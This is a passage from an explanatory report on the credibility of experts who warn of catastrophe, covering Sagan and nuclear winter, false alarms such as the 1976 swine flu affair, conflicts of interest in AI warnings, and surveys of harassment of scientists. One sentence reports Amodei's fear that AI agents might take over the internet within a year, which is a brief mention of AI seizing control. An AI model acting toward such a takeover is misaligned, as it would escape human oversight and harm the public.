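An endorsement did so much more harm than Wilson's call to cut emissions from coal perhaps because it suggests disagreement on more issues. People who are unsure how good a source is may judge it partly by whether it agrees with them. Someone who likes coal disagrees with Wilson about coal, but a Trump supporter may infer from an endorsement of Biden that the speaker is an opponent on taxes and immigration too, and then suspect bias in whatever the speaker says next. Zhang found that trust fell most among Trump supporters who had not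 expected *Nature* to take sides, which is consistent with their having learned something new about the journal. Expertise also matters, because a climate scientist's research bears on coal emissions but not on how a voter should weigh a pandemic against tax policy.

Some of the difference may come from method. The main result for Wilson is an average over all participants, which can hide a split between groups. In Zhang's experiment, trust that *Nature* was well informed fell by only about 0.27 standard deviations across both camps, roughly a third of the fall among Trump supporters. Which policy positions seem partisan also changes over time. Since the pandemic, a scientist's recommendation of compulsory vaccination may sound to many Americans like an endorsement of a candidate.

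Scientists can also lose credibility by revealing their politics in individual posts. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, examined the posts of nearly 98,000 American academics on Twitter between 2016 and 2022. Of these academics, 44 per cent had taken a side on at least one of five divisive subjects, such as abortion or immigration, compared with 7 per cent of other American users. The researchers then showed invented profiles of scientists, based on real posts, to 1,700 Americans. Participants rated a strongly Democratic scientist 11 per cent less credible than a neutral one, and a strongly Republican scientist 39 per cent less credible. More moderate posts lowered credibility by 7 to 9 per cent.

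The same researchers surveyed 135 journalists, many of them liberal. The journalists rated Republican scientists 33 per cent less credible than neutral ones and were 40 per cent less likely to want their opinion pieces in a newsletter. They hardly marked down Democrats. An expert's old posts may therefore affect whether she reaches an audience. Another 128 scientists predicted a larger penalty than the public had imposed, so some experts may be keeping quiet because they overestimate the penalty.

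American results probably overstate how much credibility experts in other countries lose by speaking out. Cologna and colleagues surveyed 68 countries and in most of them found no credible link between people's politics and their trust in scientists.

Hyde argues in *Science Shouldn't Be Political* that scientists should stay out of politics except in rare cases. Experts on global catastrophe could reasonably say that theirs is one of them. But they would still need a reason to think an endorsement would work, and *Nature*'s endorsement persuaded almost nobody.

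### Officials

For officials, the usual fear is that an expert who campaigns will no longer be listened to as an adviser. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke gives the example of a petition that scientists signed in the 1980s about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Pielke believes the petition deprived the country of a valuable independent assessment of the plan.

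Some physicists, however, evidently kept enough of the government's trust to examine the programme, even while thousands of others were refusing its money. In 1987 the American Physical Society published a long technical study of the laser and particle-beam weapons that the shield might use. Its panel had access to secret material and concluded that researchers needed at least another decade to find out whether such weapons would work. An official may care more about what a particular adviser has signed than about the politics of physicists in general.

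### Colleagues and the Sagan effect

An expert's peers review her papers and decide whether she gets grants and jobs. They can also check her work, which the public usually cannot. *Advocacy*, a study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, therefore treats credibility with peers separately from credibility with the public. Women, who already face more obstacles in science, especially worry about losing credibility with their peers, according to *The role of gender in peer-group perceptions of climate scientists' media statements*.

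Scientists call the belief that popularisers are weaker researchers the "Sagan effect", after Carl Sagan, whose 1980 television series *Cosmos* made him famous worldwide. The belief seems to be mostly false. In *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically* (2008), Pablo Jensen and colleagues examined several thousand researchers at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and found that those who did more public outreach were also more active academically. Sagan himself published about 500 papers in less than forty years. The study is evidence against the idea that popularisers have failed at research, but it does not show that outreach improves anyone's science, because productive researchers may simply get more invitations.

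In a 2006 Royal Society survey of 1,485 British researchers, one in five agreed that their peers think less of scientists who engage with the public. It is less clear that this disapproval harms careers. Jensen and colleagues found that outreach had almost no effect on them. Alabrese and colleagues cite research in which academics who were active on Twitter gained citations and did better on the job market.

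Most of the scientists in these studies were explaining their work, and few were warning the public that civilisation might end. Such a warning depends on many more assumptions, so colleagues have more to object to. Sagan gave one three years after *Cosmos*.

### Nuclear winter

On 30 October 1983 Sagan told *Parade*'s millions of readers that a nuclear war could plunge the world into darkness and cold. A public conference in Washington began the next day. Sagan had written the paper behind the warning with Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman and James Pollack, but it did not appear in *Science* until 23 December. About a hundred scientists had examined the work at a private meeting in April, but for nearly eight weeks no one else who doubted the magazine article could check it against a published paper.

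The model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, without winds, oceans or seasons. In its main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, inland temperatures fell to between -15 and -25°C. Even 100 megatons dropped on cities produced a severe freeze. In *Foreign Affairs* that winter, Sagan used these results to argue that both superpowers should reduce their arsenals below a threshold, very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which he thought a war might cause a climatic catastrophe.

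Other scientists attacked both the model and the campaign. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, complained in *Nature* in 1984 that using a speculative theory to call for particular political action harmed the reputation of science. Kerry Emanuel, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in the same journal in 1986 that the research had become notorious for its lack of scientific integrity. That year the climate modellers Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported results from a three-dimensional model in which warm oceans limited the cooling, a milder outcome that some people called "nuclear autumn". They rejected the sharp threshold and thought an apocalyptic freeze very unlikely, though they still feared for the world's harvests.

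Officials took nuclear winter more seriously than the critics might have expected. The Pentagon took Sagan's science into account, telling Congress in 1985 that nuclear winter was possible, but it did not adopt the policy he wanted. It argued instead that the possibility made deterrence and missile defence more important.

In January 1991, when Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan and Turco warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests across South Asia. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist who debated Sagan on television, expected rain to wash it out within days. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf, but little of it rose very high, and South Asia's harvests were not damaged. Sagan listed the forecast among his mistakes in *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995).

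His critics took the Kuwait fires as evidence against nuclear winter itself. This was only partly fair. The theory depends on smoke climbing into the upper atmosphere, and the smoke from Kuwait did not. But a burning city could produce one enormous column of hot air, unlike hundreds of separate fires in a desert. Smoke from forest fires in British Columbia in 2017 did climb far into the stratosphere because sunlight heated its soot, much as the nuclear winter theory predicts.

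In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences considered electing Carl Sagan. At least one member objected, and Sagan fell well short of the two-thirds he needed in the vote that followed. The biologist Lynn Margulis, a member and his former wife, told him that colleagues were jealous of his skill as a communicator and his outspokenness, especially on nuclear winter. Other members thought his research was not strong enough. Nobody knows how many votes each reason accounted for. Harvard had refused him tenure in 1968, twelve years before *Cosmos*, so some colleagues doubted him before he was famous on television.

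Other scientists who worked on nuclear winter did well. Turco won a MacArthur fellowship in 1986. Paul Crutzen, whose 1982 paper with John Birks had first drawn attention to the smoke, shared a Nobel Prize in 1995 for work on the ozone layer. Schneider often appeared on television and entered the Academy in 2002. Speaking about the end of civilisation may have kept Sagan out of the Academy, but it did not ruin his career, and the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal in 1994.

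Later modelling has moved partway back towards Sagan's position. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate 150 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere. The simulated world cooled by 7 to 8 degrees on average and stayed cold for years. The main dispute now is how much soot a war would send into the upper atmosphere. Researchers at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that very little would get there. Robock and colleagues replied that the Los Alamos team had modelled an area with too little to burn.

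Congress asked the National Academies to study the environmental effects of nuclear war, and their committee published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in 2025. The committee did not settle how severe a nuclear winter would be. It found large gaps in knowledge at every stage, including how much material in a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise, and called for more research.

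More than forty years after the *Parade* article, its central warning has been neither confirmed nor refuted. Sagan could still have avoided some of the trouble. He publicised the work before the paper was published, which gave his critics a grievance that did not depend on the science, and the threshold he used to justify disarmament was one of the first parts of the argument to fail. But he might have thought speaking out was worth losing a seat in the Academy. In 2000 Mikhail Gorbachev said that the models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act.

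### When the disaster does not come

Sagan's Kuwait forecast was wrong because the wells burned and the smoke did not have the effects he had feared. Most warnings never get such a clear test. Suppose a virologist says that a new strain of flu has a 10 per cent chance of causing a pandemic this year. If no pandemic follows, that does not make her wrong, because she gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance. If she misread her laboratory results, her forecast was a bad one even if a pandemic follows.

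If an expert made many forecasts, people could eventually tell whether she was overestimating the risks. If she gave ten independent warnings at 10 per cent each, and her figures were right, there would be a 35 per cent chance that none came true. With thirty warnings, the chance would be only about 4 per cent, so if none came true, people could reasonably conclude that her figures were too high. But an expert on global catastrophe will never have thirty forecasts with known outcomes.

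In 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died from a strain of flu that resembled the one of 1918, and David Sencer, the director of the Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the decision for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), reported that experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic had ranged from 2 to 20 per cent. Sencer's memo gave no number and spoke of a "strong possibility". More than 40 million Americans got the vaccine, and some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. The pandemic never came, and the next administration dismissed Sencer.

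Preparing for a 10 per cent chance of another 1918 pandemic may well have been sensible. But a politician who hears "strong possibility" rather than "10 per cent" has some reason to feel misled when no pandemic comes, because they weren't told that this was the most likely outcome.

Research on weather warnings supports both the worry that false alarms reduce trust and the remedy of stating probabilities. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where more of the past warnings had been false alarms. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants deciding when to treat icy roads trusted the forecast more and made better decisions when it included a probability.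 These findings may not apply to warnings about nuclear war, because people learn to judge weather forecasts through daily practice that they can't get with nuclear war.

Some people who feared AI foresaw the same problem. In 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, one argued online that the publicity might have succeeded too early. If dangerous AI were more than ten years away, the public would see AI's benefits and some lesser harms but no catastrophe, so by 2028 the alarm of 2023 would look silly, perhaps just as the real danger was beginning. The writer advised experts to say openly that nobody knew when the danger would come, and to stay on good terms with researchers who study AI's present harms, because those researchers would probably look right in the meantime. Several readers replied that AI would keep improving so visibly that few people would feel deceived.

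Both the experts who warned about AI and their critics have turned out to be partly right. In August 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's main adviser on AI, said the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong, because no company had raced ahead of its rivals towards superintelligence. Little more than a year later, the Hugging Face attack and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown made that look premature. The warnings of 2023 escaped ridicule mainly because AI improved so fast. But they have not come true, and newer warnings have closer dates. Amodei fears that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, a period that ends in September 2027. If they can't do it by then, his critics will cite the missed date and ignore that he said only that it might happen.

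### Who gains from the warning?

Amodei's critics also suspect him of self-interest. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November 2026 legislative proposal "regulatory capture", the charge Sacks had made conditionally in September. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

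The charge is plausible because Anthropic can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than a start-up can, and because an executive who says his product might overthrow civilisation also signals to investors that the product is powerful.

But parts of the plan would hurt the company that proposed it. A government with the power to block risky training would look first at the firms with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and the compulsory wait would also affect those firms first. A warning can also be true even if the company giving it stands to profit, so the sensible response is to ask people who wouldn't. People who don't run AI companies have given similar warnings, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

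In Beall and colleagues' experiments, the effect of the fictional Wilson's proposals on his credibility depended largely on why people thought he was making them, and especially on whether he seemed to want to serve the public. They also cite earlier research in which people trusted speakers who argued against their own interests, and trusted university-funded scientists more than privately funded ones. A university physicist who models smoke is therefore likely to start with more trust than a chief executive.

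Experts who warn of catastrophe have interests too. Much of the money for research on catastrophic risk comes from donors who fear catastrophe, so researchers have some interest in keeping them afraid. Experts may also have a book to sell or a reputation to protect. People who play down a danger can have similar interests. Teller was one of the chief promoters of missile defence when he accused the nuclear winter campaigners of mixing science with politics.

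An expert can say who pays her and answer people who disagree, even though she cannot prove that her motives are pure. Answering them would address a weakness in how the public sees scientists. Of the people Cologna and colleagues surveyed, 78 per cent thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 42 per cent thought they paid much attention to others' views.

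## How common is harassment of experts who speak in public, and what does it do?

Experts who speak in public get insults and, in some cases, threats. Surveys by academic researchers, scientific journals and a campaign group put the share of experts affected anywhere from under a quarter to more than nine in ten, mainly because they covered different people and different kinds of behaviour. Threats of violence are much rarer than insults in the surveys that separate the two. No known survey covers researchers of global catastrophic risk as a group, so the evidence comes from academics in general and from scientists who work on Covid-19, medicine or the climate.

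### What counts as an attack

The Medical Republic's *Scientists endure a pandemic of abuse* reports that messages sent to scientists during the pandemic included "If you were near me I would shoot you". That is clearly harassment, but most of what researchers report is far milder, so a survey's total depends on how mild a behaviour it counts as harassment.

Oksanen, Celuch and colleagues surveyed staff at five Finnish universities in spring 2020 about 20 kinds of online harassment (*Hate and harassment in academia*, 2021). In the previous six months, 30 per cent of respondents had experienced at least one kind because of their work. The most common was criticism that went beyond normal critique, which 17 per cent reported, closely followed by offensive or angry messages. Only 2.8 per cent had received a threat of violence, and 1 per cent a death threat.

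In one German survey of researchers, the rate of harassment varies widely with which acts are counted. Nearly half of those who answered had experienced hostility, mostly doubts about their competence and condescending criticism, according to *Science hostility* (2025), from HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. About 10 per cent had faced serious attacks, which included verbal threats and vandalism. *Patterns of attacks against scholars in Germany* (Blümel and Brandt, 2026) puts death threats and physical violence at below 3 per cent.

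A survey about whole careers will also give a higher figure for abuse than one about the past six months. If one researcher in ten, picked at random, received an abusive message each year, the share who had ever received one would be 10 per cent after one year, 41 per cent after five and 88 per cent after twenty. Real abuse tends to fall on the same people repeatedly, so the actual share grows more slowly.

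Some surveys also count attacks that have little to do with public engagement. In a global study of more than 2,000 scientists, 41 per cent had faced harassment or intimidation in a five-year period, according to *Two in five scientists report harassment and intimidation*. That figure includes threats to budgets and jobs, and some of the people responsible were superiors or colleagues. A threat to someone's job can do more damage than a stranger's insult, but researchers who never speak in public may face such threats too.

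### When does criticism become harassment?

Harassment means abuse, intimidation or threats aimed at a person, while criticism is about the person's work. Kerry Emanuel's attack on the integrity of nuclear winter research was criticism, even if it hurt the researchers. Survey researchers who asked about attacks on credibility might still count it as harassment.

For *Public backlash against science communicators*, Mede and Volk (2026) interviewed 15 university communication officers in nine countries about how they judge hostile messages. The officers considered the argument, tone, number of messages, sender and recipient. Tone mattered most, and they objected more often to a fair argument put rudely than to a conspiracy theory put politely.

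Tone is easy to judge, but it is a poor test of harassment. A reader who calls a soot estimate garbage may have found a real mistake. A message can also be a threat without containing a rude word, as when a stranger writes, "I see your daughter has started at the school on Mill Road."

It is harder to judge when a large number of replies amounts to harassment. Suppose the physicist with the smoke model posts her graph and gets 600 replies in two days, all politely saying that the model exaggerates the soot, and many asking for an answer. She can't find her students' messages among them, and she dreads opening her email. If the 600 people each decided independently that she is wrong, nobody has harassed her. She should probably check her soot figures, since so many people doubt them, and she can answer everyone with one public post.

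Suppose somebody organised the replies. This alone doesn't make them harassment either, because organised letter-writing is an ordinary part of politics, and an expert who signs open letters has little reason to object when her opponents do the same. But if the organiser tells people to keep writing after she has answered, and to copy in her employer and her husband, his aim has changed from correcting the model to making speaking so unpleasant that she stops. That is intimidation, and he is responsible for it even if most of the 600 only meant to disagree.

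Some real campaigns resemble this example. One officer Mede and Volk interviewed described animal rights networks that campaigned against a primate laboratory. Mede and Volk note that such pressure is often hard to bear, especially when it comes every day, even if the arguments are fair and the tone is civil. *Global Hating* (2023), a report on climate scientists by the campaign group Global Witness, lists the abuse of freedom of information requests among the older tactics against them. Every such request is lawful and may be polite, and one meant to waste a scientist's time can look the same as one from a citizen who wants the data.

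A researcher who receives 600 emails usually can't tell which kind of campaign she is facing. Surveys rely on her judgement, so two researchers who received the same emails may give different answers.

### Who answers a survey about abuse?

The most quoted figures come from a *Nature* survey, published in October 2021, of 321 scientists in 20 countries who had spoken about Covid-19 in the media or on social media. Forty-seven had received death threats, according to The National's *Scientists reveal scale of death threats over Covid-19 comments* (2021), and 72 had received threats of physical or sexual violence. *Nature* emailed invitations with the help of science media centres, which put journalists in touch with scientists. *Raising concern over intimidation of scientists in the pandemic* (Van Noorden, 2021) says the respondents were "self-selecting" and did not represent scientists in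 general. The survey was based on a smaller one by the Australian Science Media Centre, in which 31 of 50 scientists reported trolling.

A few months later *Science* surveyed a wider group, researchers who had published on Covid-19, whether or not they had spoken about it in public. It asked 9,585 of them and 510 responded, according to Scimex's *Half of Covid-19 researchers say they never experienced harassment until the pandemic*. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents had experienced at least one type of attack in two years. *Almost 2 in 5 Covid-19 researchers have faced harassment* reports that 18 had received death threats. That is 3.5 per cent of respondents, less than a quarter of the share in *Nature*'s survey.

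Yelin and Clancy surveyed 85 academics in Britain and interviewed 13 for *Academics from marginalised backgrounds are facing online abuse*. Seventy-four per cent of those surveyed had suffered online harm after sharing their research online. Yelin and Clancy do not say in their article how they recruited participants, and academics who have had a bad experience have more reason to take part. The participants' accounts are good evidence of what abuse is like, but the percentage is weak evidence of how common it is among British academics in general.

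| Survey | Who answered | How the organisers found them | Any attack or abuse | Death threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, 2021 | 321 scientists who had spoken about Covid-19 | Emails, mostly through science media centres | 81% | 15% |
| *Science*, 2022 | 510 researchers on Covid-19 | Requests to 9,585 published researchers | 38% in two years | 3.5% |
| Global Witness, 2023 | 468 climate scientists | Emails to a contact list | 39% | No overall figure |
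| Blümel and Brandt, 2023–24 | 2,621 researchers in Germany | Random sample, 51,470 working addresses | Nearly half | Under 3%, including physical violence |
| Oksanen and colleagues, 2020 | 2,492 university staff in Finland | Random half of the staff at five universities | 30% in six months | 1% |
| Yelin and Clancy | 85 academics in Britain | Not stated | 74% | No overall figure |

Only about one in twenty of the people invited answered the *Science* survey, and the German survey's response rate was no higher. A rate this low can badly distort a percentage if people who have been harassed are more likely to reply. Suppose 10,000 researchers are invited to answer a survey about harassment, and 1,000 of them have experienced it. If 200 of those 1,000 reply, but only 270 of the other 9,000 do, the survey will find that 43 per cent of respondents have been harassed, when the true figure among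 researchers is 10 per cent. Inviting ten times as many people would produce the same 43 per cent, and the larger sample would make it look more reliable.

A survey can also underestimate harassment, because harassed researchers may not reply if they are tired of the subject or wary of emails from strangers. If only 20 of the 1,000 harassed researchers reply, along with 450 of the others, 4 per cent of respondents will report harassment.

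A higher response rate limits how wrong a survey can be. If none of the researchers who ignored *Science*'s survey had been attacked, the true figure would be 2 per cent rather than 38. In Finland about four in ten of those invited finished the survey, so the true figure would be 12 per cent even if none of the others had been harassed. Neither extreme is likely, but the Finnish figure has much less room for error, so it is the best of these estimates for academics in general. The German survey asked mainly about how researchers communicate, so people were less likely than with *Science*'s survey to answer or refuse because of the questions about attacks.

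The share of experts who report abuse is even higher when a survey selects prominent people. For *Establishing a taxonomy of potential hazards associated with communicating medical science*, Grimes, Brennan and O'Connor (2020) surveyed well-known medical communicators, chosen partly for their prominence on Twitter. More than nine in ten reported abuse.

*Attacked, Harassed, Intimidated* (Mede, 2026), a Dutch review of international research, reports that 30 to 45 per cent of academics have experienced attacks or other hostility from the public. Among media-exposed scientists, meaning those who regularly appear in the news or have a large audience online, the range is 50 to 80 per cent. Most of the surveys above fit one range or the other. But this is a narrative review, which describes earlier studies without combining their data, so the ranges have the same weaknesses as the surveys behind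 them. They also mix mild and severe incidents, so the 80 per cent figure does not mean that four in five media-exposed scientists receive threats.

### Has harassment increased?

Most of the German respondents thought hostility had grown, but HIIG points out that nobody has comparable long-term data. People may notice hostility more when newspapers write about it, and researchers' audiences usually grow during their careers.

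The apparent steep rise in harassment between two American surveys may partly reflect differences in their participants and questions. *Mental Health and Coping Strategies of Health Communicators Who Faced Online Abuse* gives both figures. In early 2019, 23 per cent of 464 physicians reported personal attacks on social media. In 2022, 64 per cent of 359 physicians, biomedical scientists and trainees reported harassment there over their comments on Covid-19, an unusually heated medical subject. According to *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment*, the second survey recruited participants through Twitter, and so reached people who were already exposed to abuse there. It also counted incidents however long ago they had happened.

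In Fazackerley (2023), a report for the *Guardian*, several British climate scientists said that abuse on Twitter had risen sharply since Elon Musk took it over. Some had used the site for years, so they were well placed to notice a change. But these scientists were among the best-known climate scientists in the country, and their experience may not match that of colleagues with few followers.

Official records give only a rough idea of how common harassment is. A Dutch hotline for threatened scientists recorded security measures for 59 scientists and other university employees between November 2022 and December 2023, according to IO+'s *Scientists reluctant when it comes to climate change pronouncements, new report shows*. Some only had their contact details removed from a website, while others had to move. But a new hotline gets more calls as more people hear of it, even if the number of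 threats stays the same. Most victims also don't report harassment. In Finland, only 3 per cent of harassed staff went to the police, and almost half of those threatened with violence thought the threat was not serious enough to report.

Harassment is not new. *Science*'s publisher also surveyed its own members about their whole careers, and 51 per cent of those who answered had faced at least one kind of harassment, in some cases for decades. Some Covid-19 researchers, though, faced abuse for the first time in their careers during the pandemic. Abuse probably rises in a field when its subject dominates the news. It is not known whether abuse has risen for scientists as a whole, and finding out would require asking random samples of them the same questions every few years.

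### Visibility and subject

Almost every survey that tested for a link between visibility and abuse found one. In Finland, 66 per cent of staff who appeared in the media at least once a month had faced online harassment, against 28 per cent of everyone else. Global Witness found a larger gap among climate scientists. Its results, reprinted with Fazackerley's article, show that 73 per cent of those in the media every month had experienced abuse, compared with 12 per cent of those who had never appeared. The most visible group was small in both surveys, with 136 people in Finland and about 60 climate scientists.

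Visible researchers also tend to be more senior than their colleagues and to post more on social media. When Oksanen and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences, the gap shrank from 38 percentage points to about 19. That adjustment may have gone too far, because it also controlled for abuse by phone, by post and in person, which visibility can cause too.

A Swiss communication officer told Mede and Volk that someone who appears in public twice as often gets twice as many negative reactions, but the share of reactions that are negative stays about the same. This is one person's impression. If it is right, an expert's tenth interview draws no more abuse than her first, and the total grows only because she gives more interviews.

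Harassment also varies by subject. In Germany, 10 per cent of sociologists reported threats of violence, death threats or similar attacks that might break the law, against 2 per cent of the comparison group. Scholars in Jewish studies, religious studies and the study of non-European cultures reported more verbal threats and hate speech than others, possibly because of arguments about the war in Gaza. Respondents often mentioned climate change, and one climate researcher described a conspiracy theorist who had entered the building. The worst accounts were about Covid-19, where the anger was mostly over vaccination.

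Blümel and Brandt conclude that people attack researchers whose knowledge bears on a disputed decision, especially one that affects people's daily lives or sense of identity, and rarely attack science as such. About 60 per cent of the respondents agreed that attacks happen particularly around contested political decisions. On a smaller scale, *Science* also found that researchers were especially likely to report harassment if they had publicly opposed treating Covid-19 with the drug ivermectin when the evidence for it was insufficient.

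This helps in judging how far the evidence applies to catastrophic risk. An asteroid specialist who asks for better telescopes threatens nobody's job or habits and can probably expect little abuse. A virologist who calls for compulsory vaccination in the next pandemic is in almost the same position as the scientists *Nature* surveyed. Nuclear war and AI are in between. An expert who models soot in the upper atmosphere asks nothing of most people in peacetime, but one who comments on whether to arm a country under attack may anger many of them. AI is becoming more contentious as governments consider restrictions and companies replace workers, and an expert on it could attract abuse both from people who want to stop it and from people who want to build it faster. These are guesses based on other fields, though individual cases offer some support.

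### Women and minorities

Women and men reported similar overall rates of harassment in Finnish and German surveys, but the kind of abuse differed. In Finland, 31 per cent of women and 28 per cent of men had experienced online harassment, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Blümel and Brandt found almost no overall difference in Germany. In the Finnish survey, 8 per cent of women and 2.7 per cent of men reported sexual harassment online, while men more often faced attacks on their religion or ideology. The gap in sexual harassment was narrower in Germany, where 12.6 per cent of women and 8.8 per cent of men reported it.

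Global Witness found the same pattern among climate scientists who had suffered abuse. Thirty-four per cent of the women said that a fair amount or a great deal of the abuse had targeted their sex or gender, compared with 3 per cent of the men. Thirteen per cent of the women had received threats of sexual violence. Nineteen per cent of the women and 16 per cent of the men had received threats of physical violence.

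Groups that report similar amounts of abuse can therefore suffer unequal harm. A man who is told that his model is worthless can tell himself that the attack is about the model, but a woman threatened with rape can't explain the threat away like that. German women were also more likely than men to say that attacks had hurt them personally, and junior researchers felt more hurt and threatened than professors, although both groups faced similar attacks.

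The evidence on ethnicity is thinner. In Finland, 39 per cent of staff who considered themselves members of a minority had experienced harassment, against 29 per cent of others. After adjustment, the difference was about 8 percentage points. The question was not specific to ethnic minorities, so the effect of ethnicity can't be separated out. The British academics surveyed by Yelin and Clancy described explicitly racist threats, messages telling people who did not look white to go back to their own country, and abuse over disability and body size. One woman replied "What do you think?" when Yelin and Clancy asked whether the abuse was connected to personal characteristics. She is an immigrant who speaks about vaccines and describes herself as plus-sized.

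### Distress and lost work

More than 40 per cent of the scientists in *Nature*'s survey reported emotional or psychological distress, and 30 per cent felt that their reputation had suffered, according to Times Higher Education's *Covid experts get violent threats after speaking out on pandemic* (2021). Among climate scientists who had experienced abuse, 51 per cent reported anxiety, 48 per cent a loss of productivity and 21 per cent depression, according to PBS's *39% of Climate Scientists Report Online Harassment* (2023). Inquirer News' *Abuse, threats proliferate online vs climate scientists* (2023) reports that nearly a third of the women had trouble sleeping.

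These figures depend on people's own judgement of what the abuse did to them. Oksanen and colleagues instead gave everyone in their survey a standard distress questionnaire, whether or not they had been harassed. On a scale from 0 to 36, harassed staff scored 13.5 on average and the others 12.9, a real but very small difference.

The average difference of about 0.6 points in the Finnish survey could come from a few people in serious distress. If nine harassed researchers in ten were unaffected and the tenth scored six points higher, the average would rise by 0.6. Most harassed staff in Finland had not received threats, so it would be surprising if they were all in distress. Because the survey took place at one point in time, it also can't rule out that some people were already anxious and so read more hostility into the messages they received.

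In the worst cases, Yelin and Clancy's respondents reported going to hospital, having suicidal thoughts, taking long periods of sick leave, and having to leave a job or move house. Two of the 510 researchers in *Science*'s survey had moved to a safe house. Such cases seem to be rare, but experts can't know beforehand whether they will face one.

Abuse from colleagues may do more harm than abuse from strangers. About 18 per cent of the harassed staff in Finland said the harasser belonged to their own university community. These staff reported an average of 1.7 out of ten symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 0.7 among people harassed by outsiders, and they were less engaged in their work. A researcher can get away from strangers' insults by logging off, but she may still have to attend meetings with a colleague who harasses her. Catastrophic risk is a small field whose members review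 one another's papers and often apply to the same funders, so harassment from within it would be hard to escape.

### Who goes quiet and who speaks more

A chilling effect occurs when experts say less in public because they have faced attacks or fear them. According to the Australian Science Media Centre, around 60 per cent of the scientists in *Nature*'s survey said that trolling and personal attacks had affected their willingness to speak to the media, compared with around 40 per cent in the centre's own smaller survey. Those who faced the most frequent attacks were the most likely to say that the effect was large. Yet 85 per cent of *Nature*'s respondents described their dealings with the media itself as always or mostly positive.

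The effect was much weaker in the Finnish random sample. Staff rated on a scale from 1 to 7 whether hostile or threatening speech had affected what they did professionally. Harassed staff averaged 2.0 and the others 1.8, a difference that was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. But most Finnish academics had little public work to give up, whereas everyone in *Nature*'s survey had spoken in public during the pandemic.

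Fear of harassment can silence experts who have never been harassed. In one international survey, 35 per cent of the Dutch academics worried about harassment if they publicised their findings or commented on current events, according to Research Professional News' *Researchers in the Netherlands need guidance on coping with public engagement*. A survey of scientists who speak to the media misses those who turn down every interview out of fear and those who gave up after the first threat, so *Nature*'s figure may understate how many experts keep quiet.

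Harassed experts rarely go completely silent. All 15 of Mede and Volk's interviewees knew or suspected that some scientists were censoring themselves, but these scientists usually turned down particular requests or left particular platforms, and several later returned. One Swedish researcher announced that he would stop studying Covid-19 but kept writing opinion articles and speaking at public events. An Australian researcher did stop taking part in community events. In *Coping with an antagonistic climate*, Swedish researchers whose words the media had misrepresented said they had become more careful with journalists. Some of that caution may be useful if it leads experts to ask how a newspaper will use their quotations.

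Other experts respond by speaking more. In the Global Witness survey, 23 per cent of the scientists who had suffered abuse said it had made them more likely to post about the climate on social media, while 41 per cent said it had made them less likely to. Nölleke and colleagues (2023) also found scientists who maintained or increased their public work despite the attacks. An expert may reasonably feel that leaving would concede the argument to the people who threatened her.

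If harassment makes some experts speak more and others less, the effects do not cancel out, because the public hears from a different mix of people. Several of Mede and Volk's interviewees thought that the most visible scientists were those willing to tolerate constant hostility. That tolerance has no obvious connection with good judgement, and the most sought-after commentators in Tetlock's study were not the most accurate. If abuse drives out cautious experts and encourages combative ones, the public may hear just as much about a danger but get a worse idea of how uncertain it is.

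Experts on catastrophic risk are harder to replace when they stop speaking in public, because there are fewer of them. Thousands of climate scientists can explain a heatwave, so a journalist whose first choice declines can call somebody else. Only a few teams have modelled the climate after a nuclear war, and they disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. If one of those teams stopped giving interviews, reporters might hear only the other side.

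## What attacks have catastrophic-risk experts and their critics faced?

The surveys of climate and pandemic scientists mostly measure abuse by strangers. Researchers of catastrophic risk, and the campaigners who take up their warnings, have also faced attacks from conspiracy theorists, company lawyers and their own colleagues. The documented cases show how such attacks start but not how common they are, because an expert who gets vicious emails and tells nobody doesn't make the news.

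### A fictional outbreak and a real one

In March 2021 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of politicians and security officials. Nineteen senior leaders and experts met online and talked through an invented pandemic, in which an engineered strain of monkeypox spread from the fictional country of Brinia and killed 270 million people in 18 months. NTI set the start of the outbreak in 2022. In May of that year, doctors found real monkeypox cases in several countries where the disease was rare.

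On 19 May people began sharing NTI's report on social media as proof that somebody had planned the outbreak. They usually claimed that international organisations and the Gates Foundation wanted an excuse for a vaccination campaign. Links to the exercise circulated more than 30,000 times within four days, according to *‘The Next Pandemic’* (Cohen and Decker, 2022). The Russian state broadcaster RT promoted the story, and the American host Glenn Beck covered it in a show that drew over 120,000 views on YouTube. Some prominent Twitter accounts only pointed out the coincidence and left readers to draw their own conclusions. The fact-checkers at Logically Facts noted that people also shared a New York Post article suggesting the exercise was "eerily" similar to the real outbreak.

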